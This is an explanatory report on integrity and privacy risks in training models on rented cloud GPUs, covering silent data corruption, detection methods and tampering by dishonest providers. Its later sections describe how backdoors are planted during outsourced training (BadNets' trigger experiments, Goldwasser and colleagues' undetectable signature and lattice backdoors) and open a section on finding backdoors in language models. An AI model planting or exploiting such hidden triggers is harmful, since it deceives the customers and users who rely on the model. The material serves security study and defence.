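# Integrity and Privacy When Training Machine Learning Models on Rented Cloud GPUs

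## Renting GPUs to train a model: who controls what

Companies that develop machine learning models often train them on rented graphics processing units (GPUs), which are chips that perform many arithmetic operations at once. Training a large model can occupy thousands of GPUs for months. The provider is the company that owns or operates the rented machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the best-known providers, and CoreWeave is a newer one that specialises in GPUs. The customer is the company that rents the machines and runs its training job on them. A customer is called a tenant when considered as one of several that may share a provider's equipment.

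The customer uploads data and code and receives a trained model some weeks later. The training runs on machines that the customer's engineers cannot physically open. Integrity concerns whether those machines did the work as ordered, and privacy concerns whether anyone else read the data, code or model along the way. Both depend on how training works and which parts of the system the provider controls.

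### The training step

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeating a loop, which *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang et al., 2026) describes. The GPUs run the model on a batch, a small portion of the training data. This forward pass produces a loss, a single number that measures how far the model's outputs were from the correct ones. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased. A program called the optimizer uses the gradient to move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the loop repeats with the next batch.

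Dong, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *VeriDL*, write the simplest version of the update as

Δw = −(η / N) · Σ ∂C/∂w

where w is a weight, C is the loss on one example, the sum runs over N examples, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the move. If a weight stands at 0.500, the average gradient over the batch is 2.0 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight becomes 0.480. Large jobs mostly use a more elaborate optimizer such as Adam, which also keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares.

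Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so an error in one step affects all the later ones. Nobody knows in advance what the final weights should be, and the obvious way for the customer to check them is to repeat the whole training run.

### Thousands of GPUs in lockstep

Training on one GPU would take far too long, so engineers run copies of the model on separate batches of data and split each copy across several GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this on its own machines, where each copy may span thousands of GPUs. After processing their batches, the copies exchange gradients and add them up, and every GPU applies the same total to its share of the weights. A normal training step takes about 20 seconds.

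In most large jobs this exchange is synchronous, so no GPU can continue until all of them have sent their data, and one failed machine halts the whole job. Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3 had 466 interruptions. Han and colleagues class 419 of them, nearly eight a day, as unexpected failures of GPUs or servers. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes and up to 10 minutes to recover from each, which leaves 44% of the time for useful work. They raised this to 80% by redesigning the system so that only the affected copy restarts while the others carry on.

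If a machine keeps running but computes wrongly, its error goes into the shared total that every copy of the model applies. The copies still match one another afterwards, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

### Checkpoints

A training job regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the rest of the training state at one moment. After a failure, the job reloads the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. Han and colleagues put the checkpoint size at 14 bytes per weight, with 2 bytes for the low-precision copy that the GPUs compute with and 12 for a high-precision master copy and Adam's two running averages. A model with 400 billion weights would produce a checkpoint of about 5.6 terabytes.

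Training jobs store checkpoints in different places to survive different failures. A copy in the same server's memory survives a software crash, and a copy in a nearby server's memory survives the loss of the first server. A power failure across a whole rack can erase both, so jobs also write checkpoints to remote storage. On a rented cluster, that storage usually belongs to the provider as well. Anyone who can read a checkpoint there has the model as it stood at that moment. Altering a checkpoint before the job restarts from it changes everything the job computes afterwards.

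### Why companies rent

Ordinary companies rent GPUs because it is easier on the budget and lets them concentrate on their software, according to *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020), a paper on checking outsourced training. For the largest developers, the obstacle to owning data centres can be credit. OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own but found that lenders offered materially better terms when a more creditworthy company such as Oracle signed the lease, according to reporting by The Information recounted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*.

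Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in April 2026 that it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude, and that it would spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud in the next ten years. Trainium is Amazon's own AI chip, not a GPU, but the customer's position is the same. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the risks listed in the company's share prospectus include that the big cloud providers sell competing AI models and might favour them, for instance in access to computing capacity.

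Smaller customers have less choice about whom to trust. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (Hindustan Times, October 2026) cites a 60% rise in one year in the hourly price of Nvidia's H100 GPU on one-year contracts. It describes desperate startups signing with providers that have weak infrastructure or inadequate security.

### Forms of rental and layers of control

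*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the standard definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes renting infrastructure from renting a platform. A customer who rents infrastructure gets processing power, storage and networks, and chooses the software that runs on them, including the operating system. A customer who rents a platform supplies only an application, written with tools the provider supports. Under both arrangements, the provider pools its equipment among many tenants. Customers generally don't know exactly where the equipment they use is, though they may be able to choose the country or data centre.

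Providers rent out GPUs for training as virtual machines, bare metal or managed training services. A virtual machine is a simulated computer. Software called a hypervisor runs on the real machine and presents one or more simulated ones to tenants, each with its own "guest" operating system. With bare metal, the customer's software runs directly on a whole physical server, without a hypervisor. In a managed training service, the customer supplies its training program, settings and the location of its data, and the provider starts the machines, runs the job and returns the weights.

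Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* for virtual machines from Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS operates everything from the virtualization layer down to the physical security of the building, and the customer manages the guest operating system and what runs on it. For bare metal, CoreWeave publishes a layer-by-layer list of responsibilities. The table combines both with Mell and Grance's account of platforms, the nearest match for a managed service.

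| Layer | Virtual machine | Bare metal (CoreWeave) | Managed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power, cooling | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Network between machines | Provider; customer sets its own firewall rules | Provider; customer sets policies inside its own cluster | Provider |
| Servers, GPUs, firmware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Hypervisor | Provider | None | Provider, where there is one |
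| Operating system and drivers | Customer | Provider supplies them; customer picks versions and update times | Provider |
| Training code and settings | Customer | Customer | Customer, within the supported tools |
| Data and checkpoints | Customer manages the contents; provider runs the storage | Same | Same |

Firmware, in the third row, is the low-level software stored on a device, and it runs before any operating system loads. The customer's code gets all its information about the machine through the layers underneath it, so it has no independent way to notice if one of them has been altered. Special hardware called a trusted execution environment can reduce this problem by shielding a protected area from the machine's operator.

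Cloud providers still run their own hardware and software inside the servers they rent out as "bare metal". According to CoreWeave's *Nimbus*, a page in the company's technical documentation, every server has an additional processor with its own cores, isolated from the main one and running CoreWeave's software. This processor enforces the separation between tenants and handles firewalling and encryption, which implies that network traffic reaches it unencrypted unless the customer has already encrypted it. Similarly, AWS fits its servers with control cards of its own design and a chip that guards the firmware against unauthorised changes. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that bare-metal servers have no hypervisor to take commands, so the company's controller manages the main board directly through a private connection.

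The size of the rental also does not determine whether a customer gets a virtual machine or direct access to the hardware. Nearly all of CoreWeave's customers rent whole machines, usually with eight GPUs, so the company sees no need to divide them with virtualization. Nebius and Crusoe do not split their GPU machines either, but they keep a virtualization layer for other reasons, according to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a comparison of GPU providers.

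These divisions show who does which work, not who is able to see what. CoreWeave leaves customers to manage the data they store, and says it accesses customer data "only as needed for critical operations". AWS makes a stronger statement, that its current server design has no mechanism for any AWS operator to get into a customer's running machine. This is a limit on what AWS is able to do, while CoreWeave describes a limit on its own conduct. Customers have to take either statement on trust until they have some way to check it. Providers' contractual commitments on security are a separate matter.

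### Integrity, privacy and availability

Integrity is the property that the job ran on the data, code and settings the customer specified and that its results are correct. Someone may swap the data, so that the GPUs compute correctly on the wrong input, or a GPU may multiply incorrectly even when the input is right. Dong and colleagues' test is that the returned model should be the same as if the customer had trained it locally with the same data and configuration. This test needs some tolerance, because two untampered runs on GPUs can differ in their last digits. Salpekar and colleagues had to turn off certain fast routines before repeated runs matched exactly.

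Privacy here means that only those the customer has authorised can read its data, code or weights. Security engineers call this confidentiality. In machine learning, privacy also often refers to how much a finished model reveals about its training data. A language model may reproduce a passage from its training data for anyone who types the right opening words. This can happen no matter who owns the GPUs, so a hospital that trains a model on patient notes using its own machines may still expose patients by publishing the model. Removing sensitive records before training, or adding carefully measured noise during training, protects the people in the data from users of the model, but hiding the data from the provider does not stop the model from repeating it later.

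Availability means that the customer can use the rented machines when it needs them. Hardware failures and the provider's decisions can both reduce it. In May 2026 Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, a data centre with over 220,000 GPUs, from SpaceX, which develops the rival Grok models. Anthropic uses it to run finished models, not to train them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, reserved the right to take the machines back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide whether that had happened, and called the arrangement a new kind of supply-chain risk.

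A customer notices lost availability almost at once because the job stops, but a job can finish and look normal even if its integrity or privacy has failed.

### Who or what could cause harm

Many training problems are accidental. Salpekar and colleagues found that hardware caused 78% of the interruptions they recorded on a job with about 32,000 GPUs, and that faulty GPU memory was the most common cause. Dong and colleagues point out that software bugs and broken network connections can also leave a customer with a model whose training stopped too early.

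A provider may also do less than the customer paid for. Dong and colleagues consider one that stops training early to save computing costs and delivers the unfinished model as complete. This is easiest to imagine in a managed service. If the customer runs its own code on rented machines and watches its own logs, skipped steps would be hard to hide. The provider would more plausibly save money by testing its hardware less and leaving GPUs that may be faulty in service.

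An individual employee of the provider with administrative access might look at a customer's files out of curiosity, sell them, or tamper with a job. Another tenant might get through the isolation that is supposed to keep tenants away from each other's data and the provider's own systems. An outside intruder can get in through the provider or through the customer, which manages its own accounts and passwords. A court or government agency with authority over the provider can order it to hand over stored data or cut a customer off, and may forbid it to tell the customer.

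Security researchers classify untrustworthy providers by how they behave. An honest-but-curious provider runs the job exactly as ordered but reads whatever passes through its machines, so it threatens privacy, not integrity. A lazy provider wants to do less work for the same money. It isn't trying to read the data or produce a particular wrong model, and it cheats only in ways that cost less than running the job honestly. A malicious provider deviates from the job to get a result it wants, and will spend extra effort to hide the changes.

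An intruder who takes over the provider's control software has the same powers as a malicious provider, so the malicious case covers both. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who controls all the software on the host, its ordinary memory and the GPU, knows the model's structure and the learning algorithm, and can report false gradients. The only part the attacker cannot access is the inside of the main processor.

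Recomputing randomly chosen steps catches a provider that skips work much more reliably than an attacker who alters a few steps. Suppose a customer recomputes 50 random steps of a 100,000-step job. A provider that skipped a tenth of the steps would escape detection with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An attacker who altered just ten steps would escape about 99.5% of the time. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues warn that, in theory, altering a single step can be enough for an attack if nothing limits how far one step can move the weights.

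## Hardware and software faults that change a training run unnoticed

Silent data corruption is a wrong result that faulty hardware produces without raising an error. It can damage the integrity of a training job even when the provider is honest and careful. Software bugs can have the same effect.

### How a chip returns a wrong number

When a processor multiplies two numbers, signals pass through many thousands of transistors, and the chip reads the result at a fixed moment. If a weak transistor passes its signal slightly late, the chip reads the wrong digit. Most arithmetic circuits don't check the result against a second calculation, so the program receives the wrong number without any warning.

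*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar et al., 2021) describes a case at Facebook, now Meta, where a database was losing files. The software calculated each file's size before decompressing it. On one machine the result was sometimes zero, so the software skipped the file. Engineers eventually traced the fault to core 59 of the machine's processor, although the machine's error logs were clean. When calculating the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, core 59 always returned 0 instead of 156, but it got 1.1⁵² right.

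Some chips leave the factory with a flaw that the manufacturer's tests miss, and others weaken with use. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports when faults first appeared in the GPUs that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses for training. Testing before deployment caught only a quarter of the confirmed cases, and 40% appeared after about a year in service. The chip vendor's analysis suggests that heavy computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

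Faults can also be intermittent. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty ByteDance GPU. The correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When the researchers scaled the inputs up or down, the errors appeared only within certain ranges of values.

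Error-correcting memory catches only some of these faults. It stores a few check bits with each piece of data and recomputes them when the processor reads the data back, so it can detect a bit that flipped in storage and usually repair it. But if the arithmetic unit produces a wrong product, the memory computes the check bits from that wrong product and detects no error. On the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined, memory error counts did not correlate with the corruption, and clock speeds and temperatures looked normal. They concluded that memory was not the source of ByteDance's corruption. Lei and colleagues, also working with ByteDance, found one exception, a number in GPU memory that changed by a single bit between the forward and backward passes without triggering the error correction.

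### How one error reaches every machine

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each compute the gradient for one weight, and each should get about 0.002. If one faulty GPU returns 2,000 instead, the average is about 2.0, a thousand times too large. All 1,000 copies apply that average, and the next checkpoint saves the corrupted weight. With an optimizer such as Adam, the bad gradient also enters the running averages, so it distorts later updates.

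Salpekar and colleagues found a case like this at Meta. In a model with 2 trillion weights, 32 neighbouring weights suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers found the faulty server by working out which machine was responsible for those weights.

### Faults that stop the job and faults that do not

Most hardware failures are easy to notice because the job stops. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes about 78% of the 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, including 58.7% to GPU problems alone. Zheng and colleagues attribute roughly 1.4% to silent corruption, which would be about six interruptions in 54 days. This count can only include corruption that somebody noticed.

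Silent corruption sometimes causes a crash later. In one ByteDance job, a faulty GPU miscounted how many pieces of text the program was about to send to each part of the model. The program set aside the wrong amount of memory and crashed several lines later, with an error message that pointed to correct code. Zheng and colleagues say that in such cases engineers can spend days or weeks looking for a software bug.

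In another job, the training loss spiked but the program kept running. Engineers restarted it ten times from the same checkpoint. The first two runs spiked, the next two were normal, and several later runs spiked at different steps. A bug in the code would normally cause a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and took the affected machines offline.

Many errors do not set off an alarm. Training software usually has an alarm for infinity and for NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. Tung, Huang and colleagues simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). They found that only 1.01% of the corrupted results were infinity or NaN, and the rest were wrong but ordinary-looking numbers. Lei and colleagues found that only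 3 of 18 incidents in ByteDance's production jobs caused a visible training failure.

### How often it happens

The first large-scale evidence came from CPUs, not GPUs. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported in *Cores that don't count* that Google was finding a few faulty cores, which they called "mercurial", per several thousand machines. Dixit and colleagues found hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of Facebook machines. Most earlier research had treated silent errors as random events caused by radiation, but both companies found the same chips failing repeatedly. According to the *LLMOps database* of ZenML, a software company, later research by Meta found about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for radiation.

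At that rate, a large training job will almost certainly include defective chips. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, estimated that an event would affect training every week or two. Google trained the largest of these models on its own AI chips, called TPUs.

Lei and colleagues have since measured the rate directly, with checks that ran inside ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. They found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job with 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Thirteen of the 18 incidents came in the first half of the period, before the team had removed many of the faulty GPUs. The true rate is somewhat higher, because the checks did not cover every operation and the team found one more faulty GPU by other means.

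Meta's newer figures are similar in scale. On a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total, to silent corruption and other numerical errors. They traced all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days.

During the training of Gemini 2.5, Google's software automatically repeated about 0.25% of steps because their results looked suspicious, and about 6% of the repeats confirmed a hardware error, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). That is about one corrupted step in every 6,700. If each step took 20 seconds, as at Meta, a corrupted step would occur about every day and a half.

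A defective chip may go weeks between errors. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports checks made during training jobs on AI chips already known to be defective. The median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours. If the errors were evenly spread, an eight-hour test would miss such a chip more than 99% of the time.

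The training figures from Google, Meta and ByteDance come from clusters that these companies run for themselves, with engineers looking for the problem. A customer can't assume that a rented cluster is equally well maintained.

### What it does to the model

Some errors do obvious damage. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected faults into small language models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Some runs produced NaN values, others had brief spikes in the loss, and in some the weights permanently diverged from those of a fault-free run.

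*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes experiments on faulty machines that a cloud platform had taken out of service. The loss during training stayed close to that of healthy machines, but the weights drifted away from the correct ones. The resulting model is not necessarily worse, since many different sets of weights can perform equally well, but it would fail Dong and colleagues' test of matching a locally trained model.

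The loss is also a poor way to detect these faults. When Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a model's calculations by 1% or 10%, the loss initially changed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. In a separate test with injected faults, monitoring the loss caught only 16% of them.

*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* reports tests on faulty hardware in which the damage was closely related to how stable the training already was. There is little direct evidence of how faults affect the final quality of the largest models, because measuring this would mean training one twice. The experiments above used far smaller models or shorter runs.

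### When the software is at fault

Software bugs can corrupt results even when the chips work correctly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a detailed example from serving a finished model to users, rather than training one. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping bugs made some of Claude's answers worse while the service kept responding.

Two of the causes were in Anthropic's own configuration. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Separately, on 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty setting to servers that used Google's TPUs. It made Claude occasionally give a high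 probability to words that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might find Thai in the answer.

The third bug was in a supplier's compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and choosing among the most likely ones. To find these quickly on TPUs, Anthropic used an approximate sorting operation. The compiler bug sometimes made this operation return completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model settings. Since December 2024, a workaround for a different problem had also been avoiding this bug without Anthropic's knowledge. The bug was exposed in late August, when engineers rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround.

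Anthropic's tests missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users' complaints did more to reveal them. In a status page entry, *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared. A wrong answer that arrives on time may not count as downtime under a service-level agreement.

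Training jobs also depend on compilers and server settings. A compiler bug can be harder to find than a bad chip, because identical chips may all produce the same wrong result. Comparing different types of chip can help. Anthropic's test code for the sorting bug, for example, gave correct results on ordinary processors. Lei and colleagues' checks for faulty GPUs also turned up a software bug in ByteDance's training code, which read invalid data and then wrote to memory outside its allotted area.

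### Testing the machines

Testing machines before and between jobs is mainly the provider's task. *Proactive prevention*, by Ketkar and abhijithmp, describes Google Cloud's process. Google Cloud first tests new and repaired machines for several hours to several days, including with sample training jobs that have checks for silent corruption. It also scans idle machines periodically.

These tests take machine time and miss many faults. Zheng and colleagues found that standard stress tests missed over 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's thorough diagnostics on eight machines with known faults and caught two. All eight had passed a screening before they entered service, so their faults were harder to detect. Earlier work at ByteDance put the detection rate at about 70%. One GPU failed the diagnostics, passed them after a reboot, and corrupted data again a month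 later.

### Repeating steps

Faults often depend on the exact numbers involved, so the best test is to repeat the work that went wrong. Zheng and colleagues built ByteDance's system, which starts when engineers see something suspicious. It splits the cluster into two halves and gives both the same data from the latest checkpoint. Each half computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the numbers that pass between groups of GPUs. If the hashes differ, one half contains a faulty machine. The job drops the suspect group and resumes within an hour, and engineers identify the exact GPU later. The system had found 40 defective GPUs by the time they submitted their paper.

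Repeating a step only helps if healthy machines give exactly the same answer twice. But computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. ByteDance therefore fixes the order of operations during both normal training and the repeat. Zheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 0.01% from this, and the repeated steps ran less than 4% slower than normal.

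The drawback is that somebody has to notice a problem first. Google avoids this by automatically repeating suspicious steps, which takes about 0.25% more computing. Altenbernd and colleagues also automatically repeat the latest step when an update looks harmful, and found that this largely prevented the damage in their small models.

### Checksums on matrix products

A customer can also check the arithmetic while the job runs. Most of the work in training a language model consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and there is a cheap way to check the answer. If C = A × B, then adding up each row of C should give the same result as adding up each row of B and multiplying A by those sums. For example:

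A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The rows of C add up to 41 and 93. Multiplying A by the row sums of B, 11 and 15, gives the same values, 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a fault had changed the 50 to 58, the second row of C would add up to 101 and the check would fail. For matrices with n rows and columns, the multiplication takes about n³ steps and the check takes only a few times n², so the check adds relatively little computation when n is in the thousands.

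Rounding makes this harder. Training mostly uses 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three significant digits, so the two sums never match exactly and small faults can't be told apart from rounding errors. Lei and colleagues solved this by adding up the results inside the chip at 32-bit precision, before the chip rounds them. When the two sums differ too much, their system recomputes the suspicious part while the GPU would otherwise be idle.

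Their system also checks for errors using work that training already repeats. To save memory, many jobs discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them in the backward pass. The two versions should be identical, so comparing their fingerprints reveals an error with almost no extra computation. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents. Park, Kim and colleagues use the same repetition as a check in *SpareTrain*.

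In production, Lei and colleagues' checks slowed training by 0.86%, though this figure depends on applying the matrix checks to only a sample of operations. Checking every matrix multiplication added an average overhead of 2.35% in their tests. Over ten runs on each of eight faulty machines, the checks together found a fault on every machine, though no single method caught all eight.

Low-overhead detectors miss many faults, especially small ones. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a detector that caught 71% of the faults injected into one small language model and 63% in another. It caught about 40% of faults that changed only ten numbers. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps.

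All these checks run on the provider's machines and are designed for accidental faults. A dishonest provider could fake their results, so catching one requires other methods.

### Spare machines and who replaces a bad one

When a check finds a faulty machine, the job needs a replacement. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an openly published language model with 65 billion weights on 60 servers with eight GPUs each, with four more servers kept as spares. Hardware problems occurred almost every week. The spares added nearly 7% to the number of machines, but they let the team replace a bad server immediately and restart from the latest checkpoint. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues found that without spares, getting replacements could take up to five minutes per failure.

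A customer without spare machines depends on the provider for a replacement, and usually has to find the faulty machine first. *How-To Detect Silent Data Corruption in Distributed Training Jobs*, a guide by Kambli published by the GPU cloud company Crusoe, explains how. The customer swaps servers in and out one at a time to see which one makes the results diverge, then runs a small training job on the suspect server two or three times and compares the losses. According to the guide, a clean result from the standard GPU diagnostics does not rule out corruption. If the evidence points to a hardware fault, the customer opens a support ticket, and Crusoe may then take the server out of service and reserve a spare.

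Two or three runs are unlikely to catch a rare fault. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, three runs would all look normal 94% of the time. The customer's own job is a better test, because the fault may depend on the job's data and code. A customer who controls the software can repeat the job, but one using a managed training service depends on the provider's checks.

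Google Cloud lets customers report a server as faulty and select silent data corruption as the reason. According to Google Cloud's *Report faulty host*, the company makes "best-effort attempts" to act on such reports. Repairs take 3 to 14 days, sometimes longer. For some machine types, Google Cloud tries to provide a replacement in the meantime. Customers who have reserved its A4X machines in "all capacity mode" have to wait for the repair.

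## Deliberate tampering with a rented training job

Checks for faulty hardware are designed to catch accidental errors. A dishonest provider, or someone with the provider's access, can also damage a job on purpose. They can do less computing than the customer paid for and keep the difference, or change the model so that it does something the customer never asked for. Customers usually judge a finished model by its test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples held back from training, but this does not reliably reveal either kind of dishonesty.

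### Doing less work than the customer paid for

A provider that runs the whole job, as in a managed service, can save money by stopping early, training a smaller model or computing with less precise numbers. A customer who receives the weights can count them, so a smaller model is hard to hide unless the provider only lets the customer send queries. Lower precision is harder to spot, because the GPUs could run the forward and backward passes with 8-bit numbers while adding the updates to a high-precision master copy, and the delivered weights would look normal.

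The customer usually can't detect these shortcuts from test accuracy, because nobody knows what an honest run would have scored. The gains from training also tend to shrink over time, so the last tenth of the steps may add only a few tenths of a percentage point. If a model scores 90% on 10,000 test examples, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.6 points either way, so the customer couldn't detect a loss of half a point. Even a larger shortfall could have an innocent explanation, such as poorly chosen settings or silent data corruption.

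*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) assumes that the customer accepts the model if its accuracy on held-out data reaches a target. The target may come from the customer's experience, a simpler model trained in-house or a service-level agreement. A lazy provider can stop training as soon as the model reaches the target, which could be long before the end of the job if the target comes from a much simpler model.

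### Backdoors planted during training

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Gu and colleagues studied how a dishonest trainer could plant one. In their scenario, the customer sends the training data and a description of the network, and the trainer returns the weights. The trainer can add training examples, change the settings or write the weights by hand. It can't change the network's structure, because the customer would notice, and it never sees the customer's held-out examples.

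Their first target was a network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They copied some of the training images, added a small bright mark in the bottom right corner (in some tests a single pixel), gave the copies wrong labels and retrained the network. In one version, the mark was meant to make the network read each digit as the next one up, so that a marked 3 became a 4. This network misread 0.48% of ordinary digits, compared with 0.50% for the original network. On marked digits it gave the attacker's answer more than 99% of the time. The attack worked even when marked images made up 10% of the training data.

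They then attacked a network trained on 8,612 images to find and classify US traffic signs. The goal was to make it read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the trigger, a picture about the size of a Post-it note, was at the bottom of the sign.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on ordinary signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
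| Stop signs with the trigger read as speed-limit signs | not applicable | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

The averages barely moved, because ordinary test images don't contain the trigger. However, the network with the bomb trigger lost 12 points on one class, ordinary speed-limit signs. A customer who had an honestly trained network for comparison would have noticed the drop, but any other customer would have seen only a network that was somewhat weak on speed limits. The attack also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

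Retraining part of the network did not remove the backdoor. The researchers took a network trained to misread any type of sign bearing the yellow square, and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as a customer adapting it to a new country might. The adapted network scored 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, adapted in the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. When the researchers amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger by a factor of 20 before retraining, the backdoored network's scores fell to 68.3% and 45.1%. This strengthened the attack, but a careful customer might notice the lower accuracy on ordinary signs.

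### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Someone who knew where to look could see these backdoors. The digit network had developed filters dedicated to the mark, and the sign network had three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some kinds of model can contain backdoors that a customer could not find in practice, however thoroughly they inspected the model, if certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold.

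In their example, a bank outsources the training of a loan-approval model. The dishonest trainer keeps a secret way to change any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The trainer could then sell this service to applicants. The model would still do well on the bank's accuracy tests.

The formal definition compares two models that answer +1 or −1. Honest training produces a model h. The attacker's training produces a model h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ such that

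h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell h̃ from h appreciably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

One of their constructions uses digital signatures to add a backdoor to any model. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The attacker builds a signature checker into the model that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's answer. Random testing won't find such an input. If only one 256-bit string were valid for a given message, a random guess would succeed about once in 10⁷⁷ tries.

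This construction assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The proof covers a customer who can query the model but not inspect its weights. A customer who can inspect the weights might notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

Their other main construction also defeats a customer who can read every weight, but it applies to a much simpler type of network with one hidden layer:

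h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The honest algorithm draws the vectors gᵢ and the offsets bᵢ at random, then trains only the outer weights wᵢ. The attacker runs the same algorithm on the same data, but draws the gᵢ from a rigged source. These vectors look random, but there is a secret vector k for which every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Because cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), adding k to any input reverses the sign of every term in the sum, and so reverses the answer.

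Goldwasser and colleagues proved that detecting the rigged numbers is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers rely on the same kind of problem. The result holds even if the customer has the training data and sees the random numbers that the trainer used. A proof that the provider ran the right algorithm on the right data would not rule out rigged numbers unless it also covered their source.

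These results seriously limit what a customer can learn from the finished model alone, but they don't show that every model could contain an invisible backdoor. In large modern networks, training changes all the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting values would survive. With their lattice backdoor, anyone who sees one input before and after the attacker changes it can subtract the two and obtain k.

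They also thought a backdoor made by poisoning the training data, as in the street-sign experiments, would probably not meet their standard, because existing statistical tests can detect its traces. The title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) expresses a similar view.

A customer could instead try to disable a backdoor without finding it. A little extra training can fail to do this. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that further training by gradient descent doesn't change. The customer could also add random noise to each input several times and average the answers. This works against triggers that change the input by less than the noise does, so an attacker who knows how much noise the customer will add can choose a larger trigger.

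### Searching for backdoors in language models

The proofs concern models that choose between two answers. A language model writes open-ended text, so the hidden behaviour could be almost anything, and the trigger could be a word, a phrase or a topic. Methods for finding backdoors differ mainly in how much the searcher must already know.

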